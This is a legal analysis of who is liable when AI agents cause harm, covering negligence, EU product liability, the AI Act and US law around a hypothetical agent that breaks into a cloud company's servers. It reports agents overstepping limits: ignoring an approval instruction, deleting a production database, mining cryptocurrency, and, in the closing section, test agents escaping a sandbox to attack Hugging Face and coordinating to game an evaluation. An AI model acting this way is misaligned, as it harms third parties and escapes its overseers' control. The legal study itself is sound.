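The group judged Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", because Y marketed the assistant to the general public. Courts could expect more of an expert, much as they distinguish between executive and non-executive directors. Members were unsure how closely Alice had to watch the assistant. If it might do something unexpected at any moment, she would have to watch it all the time, and it would save her little work.

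As agents become common, a website that knows agents use it, or wants them to, might reasonably have to prepare for them, for example with CAPTCHA tests that tell people from programs. If Z had been careless about security, a court could reduce its damages for contributory negligence, and Z might also be liable to its customers.

Taskforce members disagreed about how much responsibility the model developer should bear. Some would limit it to general risks, such as invented facts, data leaks and vulnerability to hostile prompts, because no developer can anticipate every use of its model. Others replied that developers have the most control over a model's behaviour and should take strong precautions before anyone builds on it. The Taskforce is closer to the first view and thinks developers are unlikely to be liable when a company further down the chain has not properly tested the use in question.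 That company would then have to answer for its own testing.

#### How the standard forms

No settled list of precautions exists for AI agents, so an English court would look at expert evidence and industry guidance, which the Taskforce calls a "useful yardstick". According to Mandagere, the court would often examine the AI that the defendant tested and deployed, how the defendant chose a model, and whether it should have used AI at all. No programmer wrote a rule telling Alice's assistant to break into servers, so the court would concentrate on the data used to train the model and on how the companies tested its behaviour, rather than look for a faulty line of code. Y could have usefully tested the agent by blocking its access to a document it needed and recording what it did next.

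Guidance for agents is beginning to appear. IMDA's group cites publications by the Australian Signals Directorate and by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency with the research organisation FAR.AI. A company that ignored such guidance would have to explain why.

While there is still little guidance, a standard based on common practice favours defendants. An essay in Noema argues that under current American law developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that would demonstrably have prevented the injury. On this view, a developer that runs all the usual tests is probably not liable, even if its engineers know that its safeguards are unlikely to work. But common practice is not always a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for not equipping them with working radios, although most tugs had none, because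 an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

A company's own AI policies and public promises can also raise the standard it is held to. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that American claimants may use them as evidence of the care the company should have taken. If Y had advertised that its agent always asks before it spends money or opens private data, Z's lawyers would want to know how often Y had checked that it did.

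Disclosure can also count as reasonable care, because a warning lets other people protect themselves. Y's warning that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" gave Alice almost nothing to act on. A warning that the agent sometimes looks for another way in when it cannot open a file would have been more useful, but Y could have given that warning only if Y or the model developer had checked for that behaviour. IMDA's group recognised that general-purpose agents can fail in too many ways to list, but worried that if vague disclaimers were enough, every company would issue one and leave users with the risk.

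None of this determines how much a provider must specify in advance. People buy agents so that they do not have to spell out each step. After an accident, a claimant can nearly always name another instruction or block the provider could have added, and the group could not say how much specification should be enough.

The standard can also require people to use AI. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) repeats the Taskforce's example of an auditor who fails to use AI to look for fraud among too many similar transactions for a human to review individually. As professionals come to depend on such tools, a careful deployer may have to justify not using them as well as using them.

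### Approval by a human

Human approval is an obvious safeguard, and the Taskforce considers a professional likely to be negligent if they do not oversee an AI system's output at all. IMDA's group agreed that approval remains important but found it increasingly hard to make meaningful. An agent can complete many steps in the time a person needs to understand one. If it stops for approval at each step, it loses most of its value, and a user who gets hundreds of requests will start approving them without reading them.

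Vos (2026) predicts in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* that if AI gives a judge 1,000 recommended decisions, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval". A tired employee clicking through an agent's requests is unlikely to be more careful. Tschider, an American legal scholar, argues that a human in the loop cannot make up for poor design.

IMDA's group suggested matching the amount of oversight to the risk. An agent would handle routine tasks under general monitoring, with a person stepping in for exceptions, and would need human authorisation for significant decisions. Alice's instructions roughly followed this scheme. It failed because the agent, having assigned the break-in to the right category, went ahead without the permission that category required.

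Alice's safeguard was only a sentence in her request, which the model could disregard. Y could have built the approval step into the agent's tools, so that they blocked certain actions until Alice pressed a button. Z could argue that reasonable care required such a block for any attempt to enter a system without valid credentials. Y could reply that tools cannot always recognise a break-in, and that agents sometimes get around firm controls too, as one did at the software company that required its head of engineering to approve each release.

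### Whether the breach caused the loss

Causation usually depends on whether the loss would have happened without the breach. Suppose Z claimed that Alice's instructions were too weak. The agent mentioned her instruction in its written reasoning and then disregarded it, so a stronger instruction would probably have made no difference. In that case, any carelessness in her wording did not cause the loss.

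The argument depends on the written reasoning being accurate. A model produces that text in the same way as its other output, and the text may leave out or misdescribe what led to the action. A claim against Y is also hard to prove, because Z would have to show that better testing would have revealed the problem and that Y could then have fixed it.

Y might also argue that the agent's own decision came between Y's carelessness and the harm. An independent decision by another person can break the chain of causation, and the break-in looks like a decision. But the Taskforce compares autonomous AI with a child, and Mandagere explains that a child's act usually does not break the chain, even when it is deliberate. An adult who carelessly leaves a dangerous object within a child's reach can therefore be liable for what the child does with it. In its draft, the Taskforce accepted that new behaviour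 learned by an AI system could in theory break the chain, but it expected courts to be slow to find this because there are policy reasons for holding some person or company liable.

### What counts as foreseeable

Lior (2024) observes in *Holding AI Accountable* that companies that develop AI often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. The harm may still be foreseeable. The owner of an aggressive dog cannot explain why it bit one visitor and not another, but can still predict that it may bite someone.

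What a defendant must foresee depends on the element of negligence in dispute. A duty of care requires a foreseeable risk of harm to people in the claimant's position. To recover for a particular loss, the claimant must also show that this type of loss, such as physical injury or financial loss, was foreseeable. The exact way the harm came about generally does not have to be foreseeable.

The leading authority on whether the manner of harm must be foreseeable is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The boy won because anyone could have predicted that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have been expected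 to predict an explosion.

IMDA's group applied the same reasoning to a company that runs a trading agent. The company may have no reason to expect the agent to steal from other users' accounts, but it should expect that a trading agent can cause financial loss, if only through bad trades. On this reasoning, the theft is an unexpected way of causing a foreseeable type of harm. The group admitted that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the manner in which it occurs. A court might well regard money lost in a bad trade and money stolen from a stranger as different types of harm, especially since different people bear the losses.

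Alice's case has the same problem. If the judge describes the harm as "financial loss", Y should have foreseen it, because an assistant with access to a payment card can obviously cost someone money. If the judge describes it as "identity theft after a break-in at a cloud company", Y has a much better defence. Some of the group thought that breaking into servers was arguably an abnormal and disproportionate escalation for an assistant meant for daily errands. Neither description is clearly wrong, so the judge's choice between them could decide the case.

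How the harm happened can also matter when a court decides whether a provider breached its duty of care. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce accepts that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would fail. A company can hardly take precautions against a failure it cannot anticipate. But some precautions do not depend on predicting the details. A block on unauthorised access, for example, works the same way whether the agent is trying to book a class or find a cheaper flight.

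#### Expecting the unexpected

Some members of IMDA's group argued that an agent's unpredictability helps the claimant, because everyone in the industry knows that agents do surprising things. The group's paper cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards and another that diverted computer processors to mine cryptocurrency. Anyone who sells or uses an agent knowing this could be taken to have foreseen surprises and accepted the risk.

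Knowing that "something may go wrong" is arguably too vague to define a duty. Negligence law requires people to take precautions, and a precaution has to address a particular risk. If knowing that agents can behave unexpectedly were enough, every harm an agent caused would count as foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would no longer limit liability. The group concluded that claimants would probably still struggle to establish foreseeability unless they could point to a defined type of harm.

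Specific evidence can answer that objection. If the model developer's tests showed that the model tends to evade access controls when it is blocked, a break-in would be a known risk rather than one of countless imaginable ones. Each known break-in by a real agent makes the next one harder to call unforeseeable. Declining to test may not protect a company, because the law also considers what the company should have known.

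### How the Taskforce differs from the Singapore group

The Taskforce is more confident that someone will be liable when an agent acts on its own. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm caused by autonomous AI, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability depends largely on what the AI can do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have. IMDA's group adopted no such presumption and listed responsibility for unforeseeable acts as a subject for further study.

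Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places the Taskforce's sentence in the discussion of intervening causes, where the issue is whether the AI's own act excuses a company that would otherwise be liable. Although the sentence, read alone, comes close to making companies liable without fault, the legal statement still requires a duty and a breach. Z would therefore gain little from the sentence unless it could first show that Y owed it a duty and had been careless.

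The exception also depends on the kind of act, whereas the remoteness test the Singapore group discussed depends on the type of harm. Y could accept that financial loss was foreseeable but still argue that a personal assistant breaking into a server was not a foreseeable kind of act. Z would describe the act more broadly, as taking a forbidden shortcut to finish a task.

Law firms have drawn different lessons from the statement. Pinsent Masons concludes that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce acknowledges courts may find it difficult to hold providers liable at higher levels of autonomy without developing the law further. Both can be right, because greater autonomy gives a provider more to foresee and more reason to supervise, but also increases the number of acts that nobody could reasonably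 have foreseen.

The contrast is partly due to the two documents' different purposes. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, told the Law Gazette that his team deliberately avoided giving an opinion on what the law should be. IMDA's group did not make recommendations either, but it examined alternatives to negligence, including strict liability.

### When everyone took reasonable care

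Alice's story could have happened even if no one was careless. The model developer may have trained the model to obey instructions and refuse illegal acts, and told Y about the weaknesses it had found. Y may have tested the assistant thoroughly and added further safeguards. Alice told the agent to ask first, and Z had industry-standard security. IMDA's group accepted that the break-in could still have happened, because safeguards for general-purpose agents have limits.

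If no one is at fault, a negligence claim fails against everyone. In the Taskforce's words, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning the victim bears the loss. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the consultation had raised this situation as a possible liability gap.

English law makes exceptions for some relationships. A hospital has a duty to its patients that it cannot delegate, so a National Health Service trust could be liable for a fault in an outside developer's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. A company can also accept liability in advance by promising in a contract that its system will reach a certain level of accuracy.

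Z and its customers have no such relationship with Y. Z would bear the cost of the longer outage, and the customers would bear their losses from the identity theft unless they had a claim under their contracts with Z.

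## When is an agent a defective product?

A victim who cannot prove that anyone was careless may still have a product liability claim if the agent was defective.

The European Union is about to apply this kind of liability to software. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but the Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles, treat a substantially modified product as newly supplied at the time of the modification. Agents change often, so the date of first sale may not determine which rules apply. For example, a provider that launched an agent in 2025 might bring it under the new rules by giving it control of door locks in 2027.

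A directive takes effect through national statutes, and not every country has one ready. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), Germany's new law would cover apps, AI systems and consumers' lost data from 9 December. In Austria, the consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that parliament still had no government bill. Until a country has its statute, a victim there generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

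### What counts as a product

The 1985 law left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it is installed on a laptop, runs in the cloud or is sold by subscription. Software provided free of charge can count too, if a company supplies it as part of its business. Alice's assistant would qualify as a product, and the language model inside it would qualify as a component.

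The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A provider that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for the software's defects, while the volunteers who wrote it are not. Someone who downloads a volunteer project and runs it at home may have nobody to sue.

Information is not a product either. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old law, that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper defective. The maker of a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine could make a similar argument. The argument is weaker for an agent that deletes a file, because the software itself has carried out the harmful step. An agent that does harm by sending someone a false message is harder to classify.

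### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect, or that EU or national law requires. An agent that books overpriced hotels is a poor product, but not defective in this sense. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the maker presents the product, who will use it, how they can be expected to use and misuse it, and which other products it will work with. A browsing agent will encounter badly built websites and other companies' agents, so its safety depends partly on how it handles them.

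Warnings help a provider less under the Directive than in negligence. According to the Directive's recitals, a provider cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects" of a product. Company Y's statement that its assistant might act unexpectedly would therefore not make an unsafe assistant safe.

According to the recitals, a maker that designs a product with the ability "to develop unexpected behaviour" also remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The passage concerns products that learn or gain features after sale, whereas many agents run on a model that stays fixed between updates and can surprise people from the first day. A court could read the passage to cover these agents too, since the stated reason is that people expect makers to design software that prevents hazardous behaviour. However, recitals only guide interpretation, and the claimant still has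 to establish a defect.

Public expectations are hard to determine for a new technology. Every general-purpose agent sometimes makes mistakes, and the Directive sets no acceptable error rate. A court could regard an assistant that deletes the wrong folder once in a million tasks as remarkably safe, or it could find that people expect software never to do this without asking. A safer competing product does not by itself prove a defect. But one successful claim might help other claimants, because a court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Lawyers will probably argue that all copies of one version of an agent form such a series.

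Whether an agent is defective also depends on how it came to cause the harm. If a user tells an agent to erase a disk and it does, the obvious explanation for the loss is the instruction, unless people could expect the agent to ask for confirmation first. The claimant has a much better case if the agent disregarded a clear limit, because obeying such limits is part of what makes an agent safe to use. If an outsider deceived the agent, the weakness that let the deception succeed can itself be a defect.

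#### Changes after the sale

Makers of ordinary goods lose control of them when they sell them, and can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose later. Providers of agents usually keep control after the sale, because under the Directive a manufacturer controls a product for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through someone else. During that time, it cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose later if the defect came from its software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

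Suppose Y's assistant worked safely for a year, then began overriding users' limits after Y switched to a newer model. Y could not defend itself by showing that the original version was safe. The Directive does not oblige Y to issue updates, but Y can be liable for the harm a dangerous version causes if Y leaves it in use.

### Who has to pay

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which includes any company that develops a product, has one designed for it, or puts its own name on a product somebody else made. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a business selling an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer. Januschewsky, a communications consultant who builds software with an AI coding tool, expects the change to matter more than the AI Act for one-person firms that make their own apps.

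The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the whole product. If a flaw in the language model makes an agent unsafe, the victim can claim full compensation from the provider or from the model developer. The model developer is not liable if it proves that the defect was due to the provider's design or to instructions the provider gave the developer. For example, the developer might show that the model behaved safely until the provider connected it to a tool with no limits on deletion.

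Many model developers are outside the EU, in which case a victim can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. If the victim cannot identify any such company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces if they make a consumer believe they are the seller.

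A deployer that only uses an agent is not on the list, but it joins if it builds the agent for its own use, sells it under its own name, or substantially modifies it outside the original maker's control and then puts it to use. A clinic that connected a scheduling agent to its drug pumps would probably have substantially modified it, because the connection would give the agent a new purpose and create a new danger.

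### Which losses count

The Directive gives a right to compensation only to natural persons, and only for the types of loss it lists. However, an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the victim's claim.

| Loss | Covered? | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | An agent changes a prescription and the patient falls ill |
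| Damage to private property, or to property with mixed private and business use | Yes, except the defective product itself | A home agent switches off the heating and the pipes burst |
| Damage to property used only for business | No | The same agent ruins a workshop's machines |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Yes | An agent wipes a student's personal diary |
| Destruction or corruption of data used for work, even partly | No | An agent wipes a freelancer's client files |
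| Leaked data, invasion of privacy, discrimination | Not by themselves | An agent publishes a customer's bank statements |
| Pure economic loss | No | An agent buys the wrong shares |

Compensation for a covered loss includes its financial consequences, such as an injured person's lost wages. For losses the Directive does not cover, victims may use other laws, such as data protection law for data leaks.

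The Directive's exclusions leave much of the money and business data that agents put at risk outside its coverage. ActuIA contrasts the new rules with JPMorgan Chase's warning to customers on 13 October 2026 that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent. The Directive would not shift those losses to the agent's provider.

It would not help the victims in Alice's case either. Z is a company, and it lost business. Z's customers were individuals, but the agent exposed their documents without destroying them, and the money they lost to identity thieves is pure economic loss.

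### Proof, and risks that nobody could discover

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage, and that the defect caused the damage. With an agent, most of the evidence is on the provider's servers, including the standing instructions, the record of each tool the agent called, and the results of earlier tests. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the provider to disclose evidence. Judges must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but they can require the provider to present technical material in a form an outsider can follow.

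The Directive also tells courts when to presume part of the case. They presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. A broader presumption applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the case involves machine learning. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or a causal link, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

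With these presumptions, a claimant has much less to prove about what better testing would have achieved. Someone with a covered loss could point to a log in which the agent noted a limit and then ignored it, and Y would have to explain why that was not a malfunction.

Y still has one defence that resembles foreseeability. A company is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so Y's own ignorance is irrelevant. Because Y keeps control through updates, it also has to keep up with research published after launch.

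As with foreseeability, whether the defence applies depends largely on how broadly the court describes the problem. A broad description, such as the lack of a reliable barrier against unauthorised access, seems closer to the purpose of the defence, which is to protect companies from liability for defects that science could not yet detect. Running an agent thousands of times in a closed test environment is ordinary engineering, so a fault that such a test would reveal is hard to call undiscoverable.

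Member states may keep existing laws that deny companies this defence, and they may remove it for particular categories of product if the public interest justifies it. On most other points they cannot make the rules stricter or looser. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, though a substantial modification restarts that period.

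### A family's photographs and a firm's advertising budget

A father asks an agent on the family laptop to free up space by removing duplicate photographs. The agent instead deletes the whole folder, with fourteen years of pictures, and empties the recycle bin. The agent is a product, the photographs are private data, and people can surely expect software that removes duplicates to leave one copy of each picture. A court might well presume a defect because the malfunction is obvious, and the provider would probably lose on liability.

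The father may still receive very little compensation. If he can download the pictures from an online backup for free, he has no material loss. If he pays a specialist to restore the disk, he can claim the fee. If the pictures are permanently lost, their market value is close to zero, and compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. The provider could also ask the court to reduce the award if the father was at fault, for example because he ignored a prompt to make a backup. The claim doesn't cover any pictures the mother took as a wedding photographer, because she used them for work.

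In the other case, a furniture company gives an advertising agent €60,000 for a three-month campaign. The agent misreads its own figures and spends everything in one night on advertisements in a country where the company does not deliver. This agent is at least as faulty as the first, and the loss is far larger. The company has no claim under the Directive, because it is not a natural person and its loss is purely economic. A self-employed carpenter who lost money the same way is a natural person but would still have no claim, because the loss is purely economic.

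The furniture company would have to rely on its contract with the provider, or on national negligence law, where financial loss is hard to recover. It could not use the Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions in either claim.

### Who must do what under the AI Act

The AI Act mostly sets duties that public authorities enforce, and does not itself entitle victims to compensation. It divides these duties between providers and deployers. A provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. According to the definitions in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so Alice is not a deployer.

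The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, AI systems that are themselves such products, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, unlike one that books gym classes.

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to meet the Act's safety requirements, run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, have the system assessed before sale and correct faults afterwards. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign people with the competence and authority to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and report the problem. The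 division broadly follows what each side can control, much like the list that IMDA's group drew up for Alice's case.

#### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it so. The last possibility is the most important for agents, because a deployer can change an agent's purpose with a one-sentence instruction. If a retailer buys a general office assistant to summarise emails and then tells it to reject weak job applications, the retailer has probably made the assistant a high-risk system and become its provider.

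The company that built the assistant then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the retailer comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original company to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Authorities can fine the company if it does not. These duties do not apply if the company has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That exception gives sellers of general-purpose agents an easy way to leave the whole burden with their customers, who usually know much less about how the agent works.

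#### Which duties apply now

The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules, including those on deployers who become providers, partly because technical standards were lacking. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026.

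| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the extra time for older systems to mark AI-generated content |
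| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for sensitive uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses that the amendments did not suspend duties already in force. In December 2026, the developer of the model behind an agent must therefore comply with the rules for general-purpose models. The agent's provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, though under the amendments they no longer have to guarantee a particular level.

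The rules apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive only if their design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030. Frequent updates may bring many agents under the rules sooner. If the same company or corporate group develops both the agent and its general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the agent, with exceptions for some sectors.

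#### How a breach helps a victim

Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. This presumption would plausibly apply to a high-risk agent that lacks the logging features the Act requires, because the Directive's recitals specifically mention missing logs.

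This link is weak for now. The Act's safety requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force, and most personal assistants and advertising agents will never be high-risk. A breach of the transparency rules is unlikely to help the father with the lost photographs, since those rules are not meant to protect files. The presumption also concerns the product, so if a deployer assigns nobody to watch a well-designed agent, that failure may support a negligence claim under national law but does not show that the agent was defective.

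### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims who had to prove fault. It would have kept each country's negligence rules but changed how claimants proved their case. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. If a company refused, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

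The proposal also contained a presumption of causation. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the breach had probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output had led to the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove.

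The proposal covered any loss that national law protected, so companies could have used it too. It might have helped the furniture company link careless testing to the agent's spending. But the company would still have had to prove that the testing was careless, and any national restrictions on claims for pure economic loss would have remained.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba described the withdrawal as "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Her answer does not address compensation, which the AI Act leaves to other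 laws.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green politician, wants a new act to cover testing and development as well. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview programme, raises the same concern and links the debate to recent incidents involving agents that had not yet been commercially released. The Product Liability Directive has a gap here, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A company whose experimental agent harms a stranger during a test could rely on that defence.

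### Design defects and warnings in American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts generally recognise three kinds of defect. One is a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a bad weld on a ladder. This category rarely fits software, because every copy is the same.

A design defect affects every unit. Many states compare the product's risks with its benefits and require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Some, including California, also let a claimant show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is close to the European test. Failure to warn means the maker did not tell users about a foreseeable risk that a reasonable warning would have reduced.

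Lawyers call these claims strict liability, but the tests for design and warnings cover much the same choices as negligence does, so claimants usually plead both. In June 2026 Michael Lines sued OpenAI in San Francisco for defective design and failure to warn, pleading each in both strict liability and negligence, as Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) shows.

#### Whether software is a product

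American judges have often treated software as a service, or its content as ideas and speech, and rejected product liability claims on that basis. The most important ruling the other way on generative AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot after her teenage son killed himself. The company asked the judge to dismiss the product claims, arguing that its software was not a product. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the judge rejected this categorical argument and let the strict liability claim for defective design continue.

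The judge said product liability could cover defects in the app but not the ideas the app expressed. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) cautiously summarises the ruling as holding that Character.AI "may be considered" a product. The ruling decided only that the case could go on, and it does not bind judges elsewhere. The judge later refused to let the defendants appeal it early.

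In February 2026 the Superior Court of California combined several suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. According to the National Law Review, the claimants allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate safety tests and designed it to be sycophantic, and that this harmed users' mental health and safety. Another suit, in federal court, concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case or pause it while a related one went on in a state court. In April the court refused, which allowed the suit to continue but did not establish that ChatGPT was defective.

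#### From chatbots to agents

Some of the arguments that protect chatbot makers are weaker for agents. A chatbot's maker can claim that its product only produces speech and that the user decided what to do next. An agent can cause harm directly, such as by emptying a folder or unlocking a door, without anyone relying on what it wrote. Judges who follow *Garcia* should find it easier to treat such an action as the result of a software defect.

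An alternative design may also be easier to describe for an agent than for a chatbot. The National Law Review points out that nobody can trace a language model's answer to a specific piece of programming, which makes it hard for a claimant to identify what the company should have designed differently. But an agent has parts besides the model. The father who lost his photographs could propose that the deletion tool keep deleted files in a bin for thirty days. An engineer could build that feature without understanding why the model chose the wrong folder, and a jury could compare its modest cost with the loss. If the only realistic remedy is to train a better model, the claimant faces the same difficulty as with a chatbot.

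The type of loss is a greater obstacle. The chatbot suits involve deaths and serious psychological harm, which product liability has always covered. Most states do not allow product liability claims for purely financial loss, so the furniture company's claim would probably fail in the United States as well. Even the father might have to argue that digital photographs are property. The chatbot rulings make it more likely that an agent counts as a product, but they have not expanded the kinds of loss its maker must pay for.

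### The AI LEAD Act

A US Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the argument about software by statute. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal product liability claim, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The definition includes software that can make or facilitate "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions", according to the sponsors' summary in the committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. The word "actions" makes it fairly clear that the definition would cover agents.

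The bill's "developer" is the maker of an AI system, so for an agent it would normally include the provider. PolicyRisk lists four grounds for suing a developer:

- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- It gave inadequate warnings.
- It broke an express promise about the system.
- The system was unreasonably dangerous when sold.

The claimant would have to prove the case on the balance of probabilities and show that the defect was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm. A breach of a safety law would count as a defect, and in some incidents a court could infer a defect from the circumstances. If the user was under 18, the developer could not easily argue that a danger was too obvious to need a warning.

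Deployers would have a lighter burden. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* says they would be liable if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. The National Law Review reports that a deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer could be sued and had the money to pay. A major change the developer had not authorised would also limit the developer's strict liability. For agents, these rules could lead to long disputes about what counts as a modification. A deployer that rewrites an agent's standing instructions and connects new tools may have changed the agent's behaviour more than the provider did, without touching its code.

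Under the bill, individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue within four years. The bill would apply to suits filed after it became law even if the harm had happened earlier, which may be a due process problem, according to the National Law Review. It would set a minimum level of protection and override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

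Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026. The Senate had referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on introduction, and it was still there in June.

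## Who answers when an agent breaks into a system on its own initiative?

The assistant that broke into a cloud company's servers to book Alice's class was hypothetical, but during 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their own agents had broken into real organisations' systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, and no outsider had deceived them into it. A person who did the same on purpose would usually have committed a crime. But computer-crime laws depend on what a human intended, and it is hard to find anyone at these companies who intended the break-ins.

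### The break-ins of 2026

The largest incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a test environment closed off from outside systems, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The main model behind the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to its technical report. OpenAI had trained the model, set the task and controlled the environment, so there was no separate provider, deployer or user to share the responsibility.

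OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to the summary of their figures in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. They were trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

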